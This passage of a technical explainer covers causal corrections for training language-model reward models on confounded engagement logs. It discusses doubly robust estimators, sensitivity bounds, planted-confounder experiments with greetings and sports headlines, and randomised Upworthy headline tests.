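$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(t_i)}{p_R(t_i)}\,y_i .$$

If the policy would write a text twice as often as the experiment showed it, that text counts double. On average over the experiment, $p_R$ cancels and leaves $V(\pi)$. The method needs no pairs of texts and no reward model, but it does not use the log.

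The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model $\hat g$, which is a reward model under another name and may come from the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(t_i)}{p_R(t_i)}\big(y_i-\hat g(t_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\pi(\tilde t_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde t_j)}\,\hat g(\tilde t_j).$$

The texts $\tilde t_j$ come from a fixed language model $\pi_0$, so the company can generate as many as it likes. The second sum is the reward model's forecast for the policy. Lin and colleagues show that this sum matches the core of the usual reinforcement-learning objective, without the terms that stabilise training. The first sum corrects the forecast for the reward model's error in the experiment.

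If the company knows the probabilities $p_R$, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\big[g(t)-\hat g(t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(t)\big]=V(\pi).$$

Averaged over many possible experiments, the outcome model's errors cancel, whatever their size or cause. In the invented rental log, a confounded reward model forecasts a booking rate of 28.3% for titles with "affordable" and 13.6% for titles without it. A randomised test would find 19% and 20% on average. The corrections are therefore −9.3 and +6.4 points, and adding them to the forecasts gives the word's true effect of −1 point. In a single test with 100 visits for each kind of title, the standard error of the difference would be 5.6 points, far too large to detect a loss of 1 point.

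The estimator is also unbiased if the probabilities are wrong but the outcome model is right. In principle, researchers can therefore use it without an experiment if the outcome model accounts for every confounder. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely know all the confounders for text.

If an experiment picks uniformly from 5,000 texts, each has a probability of 1/5,000 and every other text has a probability of zero. A language model can write texts outside the collection, so overlap fails for them. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a language model fine-tuned on the experimental texts. They found that this worked better, partly because chance makes the actual frequencies differ from the designed ones. But the guarantee for known probabilities doesn't strictly cover estimated ones.

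### Tests on hate speech and Hong Kong texts

The 2024 experiments used Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which is far weaker than current models. Training changed only a small fraction of its parameters. The tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful for comparing the methods.

One dataset contained Reddit and Gab comments that annotators had labelled as hateful or not. The aim there was to write less hateful text. The other contained short texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests of 2019–2020. Its creators had assembled each text from randomly chosen passages on themes such as bravery or mistreatment, and readers had rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared completions from different methods and chose the less hateful or more convincing one. The table shows how often each new method won, over 2,000 pairs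 per comparison.

| Opponent | CPO, hate speech | DR-CPO, hate speech | CPO, Hong Kong | DR-CPO, Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.7% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 47.7% |
| Outcome model alone | 53.8% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |

The margin of error is about 2.2 points, so most of the advantages are small. On the Hong Kong texts, the doubly robust method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that its outcome model, a linear regression on word categories, added noise, and they describe the ratings as hard to predict.

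The judge, GPT-4, is another source of uncertainty. In a check on 200 Hong Kong pairs, 30 people supplied 600 judgements. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.170 between people and 0.219 between people and GPT-4. Assuming both answers were equally common, two people chose the same text about 58% of the time, and a person and GPT-4 did so about 61% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for one more human annotator, but the annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance on which text was more convincing. Random errors by a judge pull win rates towards 50%, so the real differences between methods could be larger than the table shows.

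To test robustness, Lin and colleagues trained the outcome model on Hong Kong data with the sign of every rating reversed, so that 60 became −60. The randomised part of the doubly robust objective kept the correct ratings. They compared each method's clean version with its corrupted version over 600 pairs. With the outcome model alone, the clean version won 54.6% of the time, so corruption did harm. With DR-CPO, the clean version won only 45.6% of the time, so the corrupted version did better. Two separate runs of CPO, which has no outcome model to corrupt, split almost evenly, at 50.5%.

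They call this condition confounded and compare it to hostile readers flooding a celebrity's posts. But reversing every rating tests whether the method still works with a bad outcome model. It doesn't create a factor that influences both the text and the outcome. A bad outcome model is also easier to spot in the data than realistic confounding, where most of the forecasts would look sensible. The method that relied on the outcome model alone was harmed surprisingly little, given that it was trained toward the exact opposite of the goal. Either the training barely changed the language model or the judge could barely detect the change.

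In theory, corruption should not harm DR-CPO on average, but the theory doesn't predict an improvement, and the paper doesn't explain the improvement. One possible reason is that the clean outcome model gives positive scores to generic texts from the untuned Llama 2, so training makes such texts more likely. The corrupted model gives them negative scores, so training makes them less likely. The first sum in the estimator should offset this difference, but it may not with a limited sample.

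### The variance of weights on whole texts

The weight $\pi(t)/p_R(t)$ has the same weakness on long texts as the propensity weights described earlier. Analysts measure the loss of precision by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted texts that would give the same precision. Suppose that each word of a 100-word text contributes an independent, normally distributed amount to the logarithm of the weight. If the standard deviation per word is 0.1, 10,000 rated texts have an effective sample size of about 3,700. This falls to about 180 at 0.2 and about 1 at 0.3. Importance weighting therefore works only while the policy stays close to the texts in the experiment, even though the purpose of training is to change the policy.

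The outcome model can reduce variance because the weights then multiply $y-\hat g$ instead of $y$. Lin and colleagues give the exact difference in variance, and DR-CPO's variance is lower if the model predicts well and the company generates many texts for the second sum. But no outcome model can predict the random variation among readers of the same text, which the weights still amplify. Suppose each row records one visit, titles differ little, and the weights vary widely. Even a perfect outcome model would then remove only about 20% of the variance at a booking rate of 20%, and about 2% at a click-through rate of 2%. It would help more if each row averaged many views of a text.

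Choosing a different estimator doesn't fully solve the problem. *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects* (2026) cites a proof by Kramer and colleagues that meaningful estimation is impossible for very high-dimensional treatments without assuming that only a few features matter (sparsity). This holds even if each treatment appears more than once.

The correction can be too noisy even with few options. In Jin and Syrgkanis's benchmark of summarising systems, it improved the log-only estimates but worsened a method that used only the experiment. That method's typical error, averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 outcomes, rose from 0.084 to 0.161. With 100 outcomes spread over 20 systems, each system had about five outcomes, and each outcome had a weight of 20.

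Pooling the two datasets is a less demanding alternative. One method that they tested fits a single reward model to both, minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{experiment}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{log}}$$

plus a penalty on large coefficients, and chooses $\lambda$ by how well the result predicts held-out experimental outcomes. This accepts some bias from the log in exchange for less noise. Over 48 settings, its regret was on average 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone. The differences were small relative to their standard errors. A company could train a reward model on titles in the same way, but the held-out outcomes would have to come from randomised titles.

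### Bounding the error

A company that hasn't run an experiment can still ask how large the error might be. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) extend the theory of Chernozhukov and colleagues to language models. They study distribution shift, in which a model is trained on labelled texts from one source and must perform well on unlabelled texts from another. The standard correction gives more weight to labelled texts of the kinds that are more common in the second source. It misses any difference between the sources that the model's representation of the text has lost, or that isn't in the text, such as who wrote it.

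Reward learning has a similar structure. The source is the log, and the target is the situation in which the policy writes every title. The weight on a logged title, $\omega$, is the policy's probability of writing it divided by its propensity. Let $g_s$ and $\omega_s$ be the "short" outcome model and weight, which omit the hidden factor, and let $g$ and $\omega$ be the "long" versions, which include it. The true value of the policy minus the short estimate is

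$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-g_s)(\omega-\omega_s)\big].$$

As in the linear formula, the hidden factor has to affect both parts of the product to cause bias. Lin and colleagues bound the size of this error by

$$|\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The table explains each quantity and gives its value in the invented rental log, for a policy that always writes "affordable" when the company has no record of the property type.

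| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2$ | Average squared error of the short outcome model | 1,561 squared points |
| $\nu^2$ | Average squared short weight | 2.22 |
| $C_Y^2$ | Share of that squared error that the hidden factor would remove | 3.7% |
| $C_D^2$ | Proportional increase in the average squared weight if the weights included the hidden factor | 153% |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between the changes in prediction and in weight | −0.66 |

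The company can compute $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from its log but has to make assumptions about the other three, which are called sensitivity parameters. (The paper defines $\rho$ as a squared correlation and then squares it again in the bound, but the algebra requires the correlation itself.) Multiplying the values gives 9.3 points, exactly the gap between the forecast of 28.3% and the true 19.0%. Property type would explain less than 4% of the remaining variation in bookings, yet omitting it causes a large error. Even an important confounder can explain very little of this variation, because whether any one visitor books is mostly chance.

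If the company somehow chose the right parameters for each policy, the bounds would be 19.0% to 37.7% for always using the word and 7.3% to 20.0% for never using it. These ranges overlap, so the company can't conclude from the log that the word helps. But a policy trained to maximise its worst case would still use the word, because 19.0% is better than 7.3%, even though never using it actually yields 20%. Bounding the difference between the two policies is more informative. The range is −1 to 30.4 points, so the company can at least see that the effect could be negative.

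To choose plausible parameters, Lin and colleagues treat a detailed representation of the text as the long version and a simpler one as the short version, then measure how much the prediction and the weights change between them. An analyst without a more detailed representation can remove known features instead. For example, a rental company could hide the recorded price from its model, measure the effect, and assume that no unrecorded factor is stronger than price. A benchmark based only on text would reveal little about photographs or reputation, and neither approach can rule out a stronger hidden factor.

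Their experiments cover evaluation and training. For evaluation, they compared results on a set of competition mathematics problems and on altered versions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The standard doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, and more so when the alteration changed the logic of the problem. The bound reached the true performance once they assumed strong enough omitted variables. However, they determined how strong by looking at the true performance, which a company relying on a log wouldn't know.

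One set of training experiments used artificial labels for Amazon reviews, generated from ten known features, some of which were then hidden. Models trained against the worst case did better than the standard doubly robust ones, and their advantage grew with the strength of the hidden confounding. With real labels, the results depended heavily on the assumed strength of the confounding. Performance peaked when the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ was about 0.8 for the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for hate speech, a 13-fold difference, and it fell at higher values. All of these trained models were linear models on text features, not language models that generate text.

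The paper concludes that the approach extends to any objective with a doubly robust form, given a suitable definition of the weight. That includes the DR-CPO objective. The weights on whole texts would still be a problem, because $\nu$ grows with them and can make the bound too wide to be useful.

### Separating stable features from unstable ones

Another approach is to try to remove hidden influences from the model's internal representation. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2026) describes a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. If most Amazon reviews in the training data are positive, the classifier may treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of approval and fail when most Amazon reviews are negative.

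The method compares a frozen copy of the original model with the fine-tuned one. It learns a stable part, $C$, that the two representations share, and takes a shift-sensitive part, $\Phi$, from the model's lowest layer. To classify a review, it keeps the review's $C$, replaces its $\Phi$ with those of other reviews in the same batch, and averages the predictions over 20 such shuffles. This gives the review's surface cues little influence on the result.

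This recovers a causal prediction only under strong assumptions. The two representations must share nothing except the stable causes of the label, and a change of environment must affect only the unstable part. The low-level features must influence the label only through $C$. Yu and colleagues describe these conditions as a guide for designing the method and don't claim that language literally satisfies them.

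The researchers tested the method on BERT, a small language model from 2018, by planting website names that matched the sentiment label in 90% of the training reviews. When the match fell to 10% at test time, ordinary fine-tuning scored 37.8 on the F1 measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 100, and the causal method scored 49.2. That is a substantial improvement, but guessing between two equally common labels would score about 50. The gain disappeared, as expected, when both representations came from the fine-tuned model. In another test, which used common words such as "the" as the planted cue, averaging the model's parameters during training worked better than the causal method, except when the researchers made the cue much stronger.

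The method is harder to apply to engagement logs because "affordable" isn't a surface cue like a website name. The word means much the same before and after fine-tuning, so the method would probably place it in the stable part and leave its false advantage intact. If the method placed it in $\Phi$ instead, shuffling would remove the word's real effects on budget and luxury listings along with the bias.

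## Experiments with planted confounders

An ordinary engagement log doesn't contain the true effect of a text, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a correction has recovered that effect. Instead, they build an effect of known size into the data and check what the trained model learns.

### A greeting that no voter saw

Before training, Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to every answer posted on a Monday in data from Academia Stack Exchange, a forum about university life where Monday posts tend to get more votes. The forum's voters never saw the greeting, so it had no effect on the votes. The confounder was the day of posting, which determined which answers carried the greeting and may also have affected their votes.

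The experiment used only questions with several answers and texts of fewer than 180 words. This left 33,194 answers, of which 4,937 (14.9%) came from a Monday. One group of questions supplied answers for supervised fine-tuning, and another supplied 11,886 pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the 1,845 pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times (51.9%).

The model was SmolLM2-Instruct, which has 360 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Loghmani repeated the training with five random seeds and had each trained model answer 3,000 unseen questions five times, for a total of 75,000 answers per training method. The word "Happy" appeared in 13.7% of answers after supervised fine-tuning and 21.2% after DPO.

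The first figure is close to the greeting's 14.9% share of the forum answers, as expected from a method that imitates its examples. The increase came in the preference stage. In one example, a student asks how to get professors to answer every question in an email, and both trained models open with "Happy Monday!". The DPO model's reply also contains bold type and web links. Loghmani suggests the model learned to associate these with high-scoring answers. Nobody planted those features, so the experiment can't show whether links attract votes or merely appear in answers that would have scored well anyway.

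An edge of 51.9% seems too small to have much influence, but the drift penalty was weak, with $\beta=0.1$. In the Bradley–Terry model, this edge corresponds to a difference in reward of

$$\ln\frac{958}{887}=0.077.$$

If the answers differed only in whether they had the greeting, the exact solution of the penalised objective would multiply the odds of the greeting by $e^{0.077/0.1}=2.16$. The greeting would then appear in 25.5% of outputs, up from 13.7% and somewhat more than the observed 21.2%. With $\beta=0.5$, it would appear in only 15.6%. The large change in the model's writing is therefore consistent with a very small bias in the votes.

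### What a placebo marker would add

A placebo marker is a phrase added to answers for a reason unrelated to their votes. Loghmani reports no test with one, so the cause of the increase remains uncertain. Preference training might make a common opening more common even when answers that use it don't win more often. For example, the model may become more repetitive and settle on stock phrases. Repeating the training with greetings assigned at random would show how much of the increase occurs when greetings have no link to votes.

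One placebo would not be enough, because the votes are noisy. Suppose a random marker appeared in exactly one answer in each of 1,845 pairs. Its wins and losses would typically differ by about 43 by chance alone, compared with 71 for the Monday greeting. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 43 would raise the marker's share from 13.7% to about 20%, and a deficit of 43 would lower it to about 9%. A rise of 7.5 points is therefore not unusual for a meaningless phrase in a dataset of this size.

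Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't address this problem, because every run uses the same pairs and so has the same chance imbalance. A more informative test would use perhaps twenty random markers and also add greetings to answers from weekdays that tend to lose. If confounding is responsible, the random markers should show little increase on average, and the losing weekdays' greetings should become rarer. Each DPO run took about an hour on one graphics processor, so this test would take little compute.

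The increase is a mistake under any of these explanations because the greeting could not have won any votes. But without placebos, the experiment doesn't distinguish a real Monday advantage from chance or a side effect of DPO.

The data also could not support a back-door adjustment. Every Monday answer has the greeting and no other answer does, so the greeting never varies among answers from the same day. Subtracting each day's average votes would remove the votes wrongly attributed to the greeting, but also any real effect it had.

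### Sports headlines with synthetic scores

To test a correction, Loghmani needed data in which the right answer was known. The second experiment took 54,553 real sports articles from MIND, a Microsoft collection of news, and replaced readers' responses with scores from a formula:

$$y=s+0.1\,p+\nu.$$

Here $s$ is the headline's sentiment as rated by a separate model (higher is more positive), $p$ is the topic's popularity, and $\nu$ is random noise. A good policy in this artificial world writes positive headlines. Real readers may prefer something else, but sentiment is easy to measure.

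In the first scenario, called orthogonal, popularity depends on which teams the headline mentions:

$$p=\text{West}+2\,\text{Central}+3\,\text{East}+\epsilon.$$

Each region's name equals 1 if the headline mentions a team from that region and 0 otherwise. The design represents a world in which East Coast teams have more fans. Popularity is unrelated to sentiment, so the planted bias affects only the team names.

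The second scenario, called entangled, adds a strong link between popularity and sentiment:

$$p=\text{West}+2\,\text{Central}+3\,\text{East}-10.5\,s+\epsilon.$$

Loghmani gives the example of sad events, which may draw more readers to a site. Substituting this popularity into the formula for the score gives

$$y=(1-1.05)\,s+0.1\,(\text{West}+2\,\text{Central}+3\,\text{East})+0.1\,\epsilon+\nu.$$

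The slope on sentiment is now −0.05, although its direct effect is +1. Moving from the lowest sentiment to the highest is associated with a decrease of 0.05 in the log, while mentioning an East Coast team is associated with an increase of 0.3. A reward model that accurately predicts these scores from headlines would give nearly the same reward whatever the sentiment, and a higher reward to headlines that mention East Coast teams.

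The policy was again SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters. Loghmani fine-tuned it on 20,000 articles, trained reward models on 10,000 more, and used another 10,000 for reinforcement learning. The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 new headlines and how many mentioned West, Central and East teams. Results for the reinforcement-learning methods are averages over five runs.

| Method | Sentiment, orthogonal | Teams (W / C / E), orthogonal | Sentiment, entangled | Teams (W / C / E), entangled |
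|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.450 | 177 / 726 / 696 | 0.450 | 177 / 726 / 696 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.476 | 147 / 579 / 613 | 0.476 | 147 / 579 / 613 |
| Reward from true sentiment | 0.917 | 103 / 365 / 430 | 0.917 | 103 / 365 / 430 |
| Reward from sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 121 / 395 / 466 | 0.881 | 121 / 395 / 466 |
| Reward from raw scores | 0.727 | 186 / 809 / 1,190 | 0.493 | 125 / 493 / 1,119 |
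| Popularity added to the prompt | 0.802 | 148 / 509 / 544 | 0.494 | 194 / 756 / 845 |
| Popularity added to the final layer | 0.822 | 128 / 440 / 499 | 0.521 | 192 / 718 / 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 138 / 471 / 531 | 0.850 | 126 / 433 / 490 |

In the orthogonal scenario, training on raw scores raised sentiment to 0.727, but the policy also mentioned East Coast teams nearly twice as often as it had after supervised fine-tuning. In the entangled scenario, sentiment barely changed from its starting value of 0.476, as expected from the slope of −0.05. East Coast mentions rose on average, but the standard error was 421, so the five runs differed widely in how much they relied on team names.

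DeconfoundLM had a clear advantage in the entangled scenario, where it reached 0.850 and the best alternative reached 0.521. In the orthogonal scenario, its lead over adding popularity to the final layer was 0.02, which could easily be chance because the standard errors of the two results were 0.021 and 0.040.

### How DeconfoundLM changes the scores

In this experiment, DeconfoundLM works in four steps:

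1. Use an instrument to estimate $\alpha$, the effect of popularity on the score. Its true value is 0.1.
2. Subtract $\hat\alpha p$ from every score, where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimate.
3. Train a reward model to predict the remainder from the text.
4. Use that reward model to train the policy.

If the estimate is exactly right, the remainder in both scenarios is $s+\nu$, the same target as in the "sentiment plus noise" row of the table. The method should then perform about as well as that baseline. It came fairly close, scoring 0.842 and 0.850 against the baseline's 0.881.

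The quality of the first step matters greatly in the entangled scenario. After subtraction, the slope on sentiment is

$$-0.05+10.5\,\hat\alpha.$$

An estimate of 0.1 restores the true slope of 1, while an estimate of 0.05 gives 0.475. Regressing scores on popularity would do much worse. If sentiment accounted for nearly all the variation in popularity, the estimate would be about $0.1-1/10.5=0.005$, and the corrected scores would have a slope of zero. An instrument avoids this by using only changes in popularity that are unrelated to sentiment.

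The paper doesn't name the variable used as the instrument. By the simulation's formulas, the team's region would qualify because it shifts popularity and affects the score only through popularity. It would yield the right answer of 0.1 as long as team names are unrelated to sentiment in the real headlines. Region would be a poor choice on a real news site, where the publisher can't build in a valid instrument and readers may click on a team's name whether or not the topic is popular that week.

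Loghmani also assumes that the remaining errors are unrelated to everything the company has recorded and that the effects of the confounder and the text add together. The simulated scores meet both conditions exactly, and popularity is recorded without error. The results therefore show how well the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how it would perform if, for example, popularity multiplied the effect of a good headline.

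A later version of the paper adds a comparison with ODIN, a method that tries to make the reward independent of a feature such as length. In that version, Loghmani reports that DeconfoundLM's objective score under entangled confounding is more than 16% higher than those of ODIN and the other baselines. ODIN is poorly suited to this scenario because sentiment and popularity are so closely correlated that a reward unrelated to popularity can't track sentiment either. If the objective score is again average sentiment, DeconfoundLM's lead is much smaller than in the earlier version, where its score of 0.850 was 63% above the best alternative.

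### Why supplying popularity as an input failed

Giving the reward model the confounder as an input should have worked here. Given the headline and its popularity, the best prediction of the score is $s+0.1p$, so at any fixed popularity, a more positive headline should get a higher reward. Yet the two models with this input produced headlines with an average sentiment of only 0.494 and 0.521.

The likely reason is poor overlap. In the entangled scenario, popularity is almost a copy of sentiment with the sign reversed. If the noise terms $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, sentiment has a standard deviation of only about $0.5/10.5=0.05$ among headlines with the same popularity and teams. The log contains almost no pairs of clearly positive and clearly negative headlines with the same popularity, so it provides little evidence about the effect of sentiment on its own.

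A network also can't read sentiment perfectly from words. Suppose its reading is typically off by 0.1, which is twice the remaining variation. Predicting the score then becomes a problem of combining two clues about sentiment, a noisy one from the wording and a more precise one from popularity and team names. The best weight on the wording is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+0.1^2}=0.2,$$

when the true effect is 1. The network gets the other 0.8 from the more precise clue, and this creates a new bias. At a given popularity, a headline that mentions a well-followed team must have had something else holding its popularity down, which in this formula is usually positive sentiment. The presence of an East Coast team therefore predicts sentiment about $3/10.5=0.29$ higher, and the network would credit the team name with roughly $0.8\times0.29=0.23$ points. A policy would then gain more from naming an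 East Coast team than from moving sentiment all the way from 0 to 1.

This would explain why both models mentioned teams more often than after supervised fine-tuning but barely improved sentiment. In the orthogonal scenario, sentiment varies freely at every level of popularity. If its standard deviation there were 0.3, the same imperfect reading would get a weight of 0.9. Consistent with this, both models performed well in that scenario.

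The policy's new headlines can also force the reward model to extrapolate. Suppose an article's original headline had a sentiment of 0.2 and mentioned no team, so its popularity was about −2. (The formula allows negative values.) A rewritten headline with a sentiment of 0.9 would normally go with a popularity of about −9.5. If the reward model scores the new headline using the article's recorded popularity, the combination of sentiment and popularity is about fifteen standard deviations from anything the log would normally contain.

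Loghmani also measured the correlation between each reward model's scores and the sentiment of headlines held out from training. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores and sentiment moved together exactly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Reward model | Orthogonal | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Sentiment plus noise | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Raw scores | 0.532 | −0.064 |
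| Popularity in the prompt | 0.488 | −0.310 |
| Popularity in the final layer | 0.494 | −0.359 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.796 | 0.797 |

The negative correlations for the two models with popularity as an input are hard to interpret. Even a perfect model with that input would predict $s+0.1p$, which falls slightly as sentiment rises across the entangled log, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that a model learned to score positive headlines lower. Training a policy depends on how the reward changes when the headline changes and the popularity input stays the same, which these correlations don't measure.

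These correlations can be misleading. In the orthogonal scenario, adding popularity as an input lowered the correlation from 0.532 to about 0.49, yet the resulting policies wrote more positive headlines than the policy trained on raw scores. The average sentiment of the generated headlines is therefore better evidence that the input failed in the entangled scenario.

DeconfoundLM avoids the overlap problem because it doesn't have to compare headlines of different sentiment at the same popularity. Instead, it assumes that popularity has the same effect on every headline and estimates that single effect. The assumption is true in this simulation.

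### If the headline changes the popularity

The entangled formula calculates popularity from the headline's sentiment, so taken literally, a more positive headline makes the topic less popular. On this reading, popularity would be a mediator and the naive reward would be right, because raising sentiment by 1 would add 1 point directly and subtract 1.05 points through reduced popularity, for a total effect of −0.05.

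The same applies to the teams, because the formula counts team mentions in the headline, regardless of which team the article is about. Under the literal reading, adding an East Coast team to a headline raises its score by 0.3.

The two readings rank the methods differently. If the story fixes popularity in advance, a new headline changes the score only through its sentiment. If the headline determines popularity, the average score is −0.05 times the sentiment plus 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for each regional mention. Applying both rules to the headlines from the entangled scenario gives these results:

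| Method | Score if the story fixes popularity | Score if the headline changes popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.476 | 0.081 |
| Reward from raw scores | 0.493 | 0.124 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.850 | 0.040 |

The first column leaves out the contribution of popularity, which is the same for all three methods. In the second column, DeconfoundLM does worse than supervised fine-tuning because it has removed a real effect of the text.

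Loghmani intends the first reading, and the example of sad events supports it. A defeat makes people visit the site and leads editors to write a gloomy headline, but a cheerful headline about the same defeat wouldn't bring fewer visitors. A simulation could make this clearer by calculating popularity from the article's text, not its headline. As it stands, the correction succeeds only because its user has already decided that popularity is a confounder.

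### When users' aims shape their prompts

The planted confounders so far concern the text's subject or when it was posted. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* studies a different confounder, the user's objective, which influences both prompts and preferences.

An invented example shows how the strength of the link between users' objectives and their prompts affects learning. Suppose half the users of a chatbot want short answers, half want detailed ones, and everyone always picks the reply that suits them. Suppose also that 90% of the users who want short answers ask about cooking, and 90% of the others ask about history. Short replies then win 90% of comparisons about cooking, and a reward model that doesn't know the user's objective will be wrong for the 10% of users asking about cooking who want detail.

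Recording the objective makes it possible in principle to learn that cook's preferences. But if 90% of users fit the usual pattern, only 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons come from users whose prompts don't fit it. That number falls to 100 if 99% of users fit the pattern, and to zero if they all do. With no such comparisons, the reward model has to extrapolate how a user with one objective would judge replies to the other group's prompts.

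*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* varies the strength of this link, $\rho$, and compares a base reward model with two alternatives. One is a multihead model, which has a shared network that represents the prompt and reply, followed by a separate output for each objective, so two users can receive different scores for the same reply. But the separate outputs don't supply the missing comparisons, and when the link is strong, each output learns almost entirely from one kind of prompt.

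The other alternative adds adversarial training. A second network is trained to predict the user's objective from the shared representation, and the main network is trained to make that prediction difficult. This is meant to make the representation similar for both groups of users, so that what one output learns is more likely to apply to prompts it has rarely seen. The paper concludes that causally motivated training can make reward models more robust than the naive approach.

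Adversarial training can also discard useful information. If cooking questions come almost only from users who want short answers, the subject of the question reveals the objective. Hiding the objective then means hiding some information about the subject, which the model may need to judge whether a recipe is good. The stronger the confounding, the more useful information the method may discard.

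Both alternatives require the company to know each user's objective, which ordinary chat logs seldom record. The company could ask users, or infer the objective from their earlier conversations. Inferring it from the current prompt would not help, because the same prompt would always lead to the same guess, and the model would again have no examples of the same prompt with different objectives. Le and colleagues also count users' objectives among the confounders that DPO inherits, and their causal version of DPO likewise needs a recorded confounder to average over.

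### How the design determines the size of the bias

These experiments show that the mechanism described by theory can operate in real training. In the headline simulation, a policy trained on raw scores failed to learn a preference for positive headlines that was built into the simulation's formula, and a correction recovered most of that preference. Real logs don't allow such a direct check because nobody knows the true effects of their texts.

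The researcher set the size of the failure by choosing the coefficient 10.5 in the entangled formula. If that coefficient is a general number $k$, the slope on sentiment in the log is $1-0.1k$. With $k=1$ the slope would be 0.9, and training on raw scores would probably work nearly as well as in the orthogonal scenario. With $k=5$ it would be 0.5, which still has the right sign. The slope becomes negative only when $k$ exceeds 10, so 10.5 is just past the point where positive headlines stop scoring higher in the log. The experiment doesn't show which value of $k$ is realistic for a news site.

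The Monday experiment is closer to real data because the votes and posting days are genuine, but the greeting matches the day perfectly, which few natural phrases would do. If hurried writers left it out of half the Monday answers and others used it on the wrong day, it would be less closely associated with Monday's advantage, and preference training would be less likely to favour it. In the tests of users' objectives, $\rho$ plays the same role as $k$, and a company would have to measure $\rho$ among its own users to tell which results applied to them.

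## Randomised headline tests as a yardstick

Randomised headline tests measure effects on real readers, unlike the planted experiments, where the effects were known because a researcher had chosen them. A publisher randomly assigns visitors to different headlines for the same article, so a difference in click-through rate reflects only the wording and chance. A reward model that has only learned to recognise popular topics has no advantage, because all the headlines in a test share a topic.

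*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives two examples of headline tests from the news site Upworthy. In one, a headline about New York's water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views (0.56%), while a headline presenting Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking got 34 from 2,734 (1.24%). In the other, two headlines for a cartoon about homosexuality had click-through rates of 2.89% and 1.00%. The better cartoon headline beat the water headline by 2.3 percentage points, but that gap mixes the effects of the story, the day, the readers and the words, as does every comparison in an engagement log.

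Such comparisons are often wrong even about the direction of an effect. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* examines 50 language features in 7,797 Upworthy experiments and 153,787 experiments at 398 news outlets. The correlational and causal estimates pointed in opposite directions 20% to 50% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, in cases where the true effect is close to zero. But the correlations were too small in one dataset and too large in the other, so no single correction factor would have fixed both. Allowing each outlet its own average did not remove the bias either.

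### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy tested combinations of headline and image for every article it published. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of these tests, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015. They cover 150,817 combinations, 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. The site ran one test at a time, and its software randomly assigned a version to each browser session. Editors watched the results and stopped a test when they were satisfied.

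Randomisation makes the readers comparable within a test but not between tests. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when a story about a celebrity spread on social media, the celebrity's fans could briefly make up most of the participants in whatever test was running. A headline tested that day might get an unusual click-through rate for reasons unrelated to its wording.

Matias (2024) reports that 22% of the tests, from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, were probably not properly randomised. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have served everybody one version until the copy expired, and then the next. Time of day could therefore confound the experiment itself by influencing both which headline people saw and how many clicked. Teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without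 these tests, and their conclusions hardly changed.

### Making a log out of experiments

Loghmani used the archive to measure how much a company loses by having only a log. Loghmani took the tests that varied only the headline, formed every pair of headlines within each test, and kept the 41,624 pairs whose click-through rates differed significantly at the 5% level. Of these pairs, 60% were for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. To imitate a log, Loghmani kept one randomly chosen headline from each test in the training data and discarded the others, as if Upworthy had never tried them.

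The reward models used representations from Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Loghmani left Pythia unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it. The input contained the article's opening, the posting date and the headline.

| | Experimental data | Mock log |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines used for training | 27,745 | 7,285 |
| What the model learned to predict | Which of two headlines won | The click-through rate of one headline |
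| Loss | Logistic | Squared error |
| Area under the curve, Pythia-12B | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The area under the curve measures how well a model's scores separate winning headlines from losing ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the differences in score within pairs follow a bell curve, 0.82 corresponds to choosing the better headline about 74% of the time, and 0.74 to about 68%. Training on the mock log was therefore considerably better than guessing. Larger models did better with both kinds of data, and the gap between the two kinds stayed about the same.

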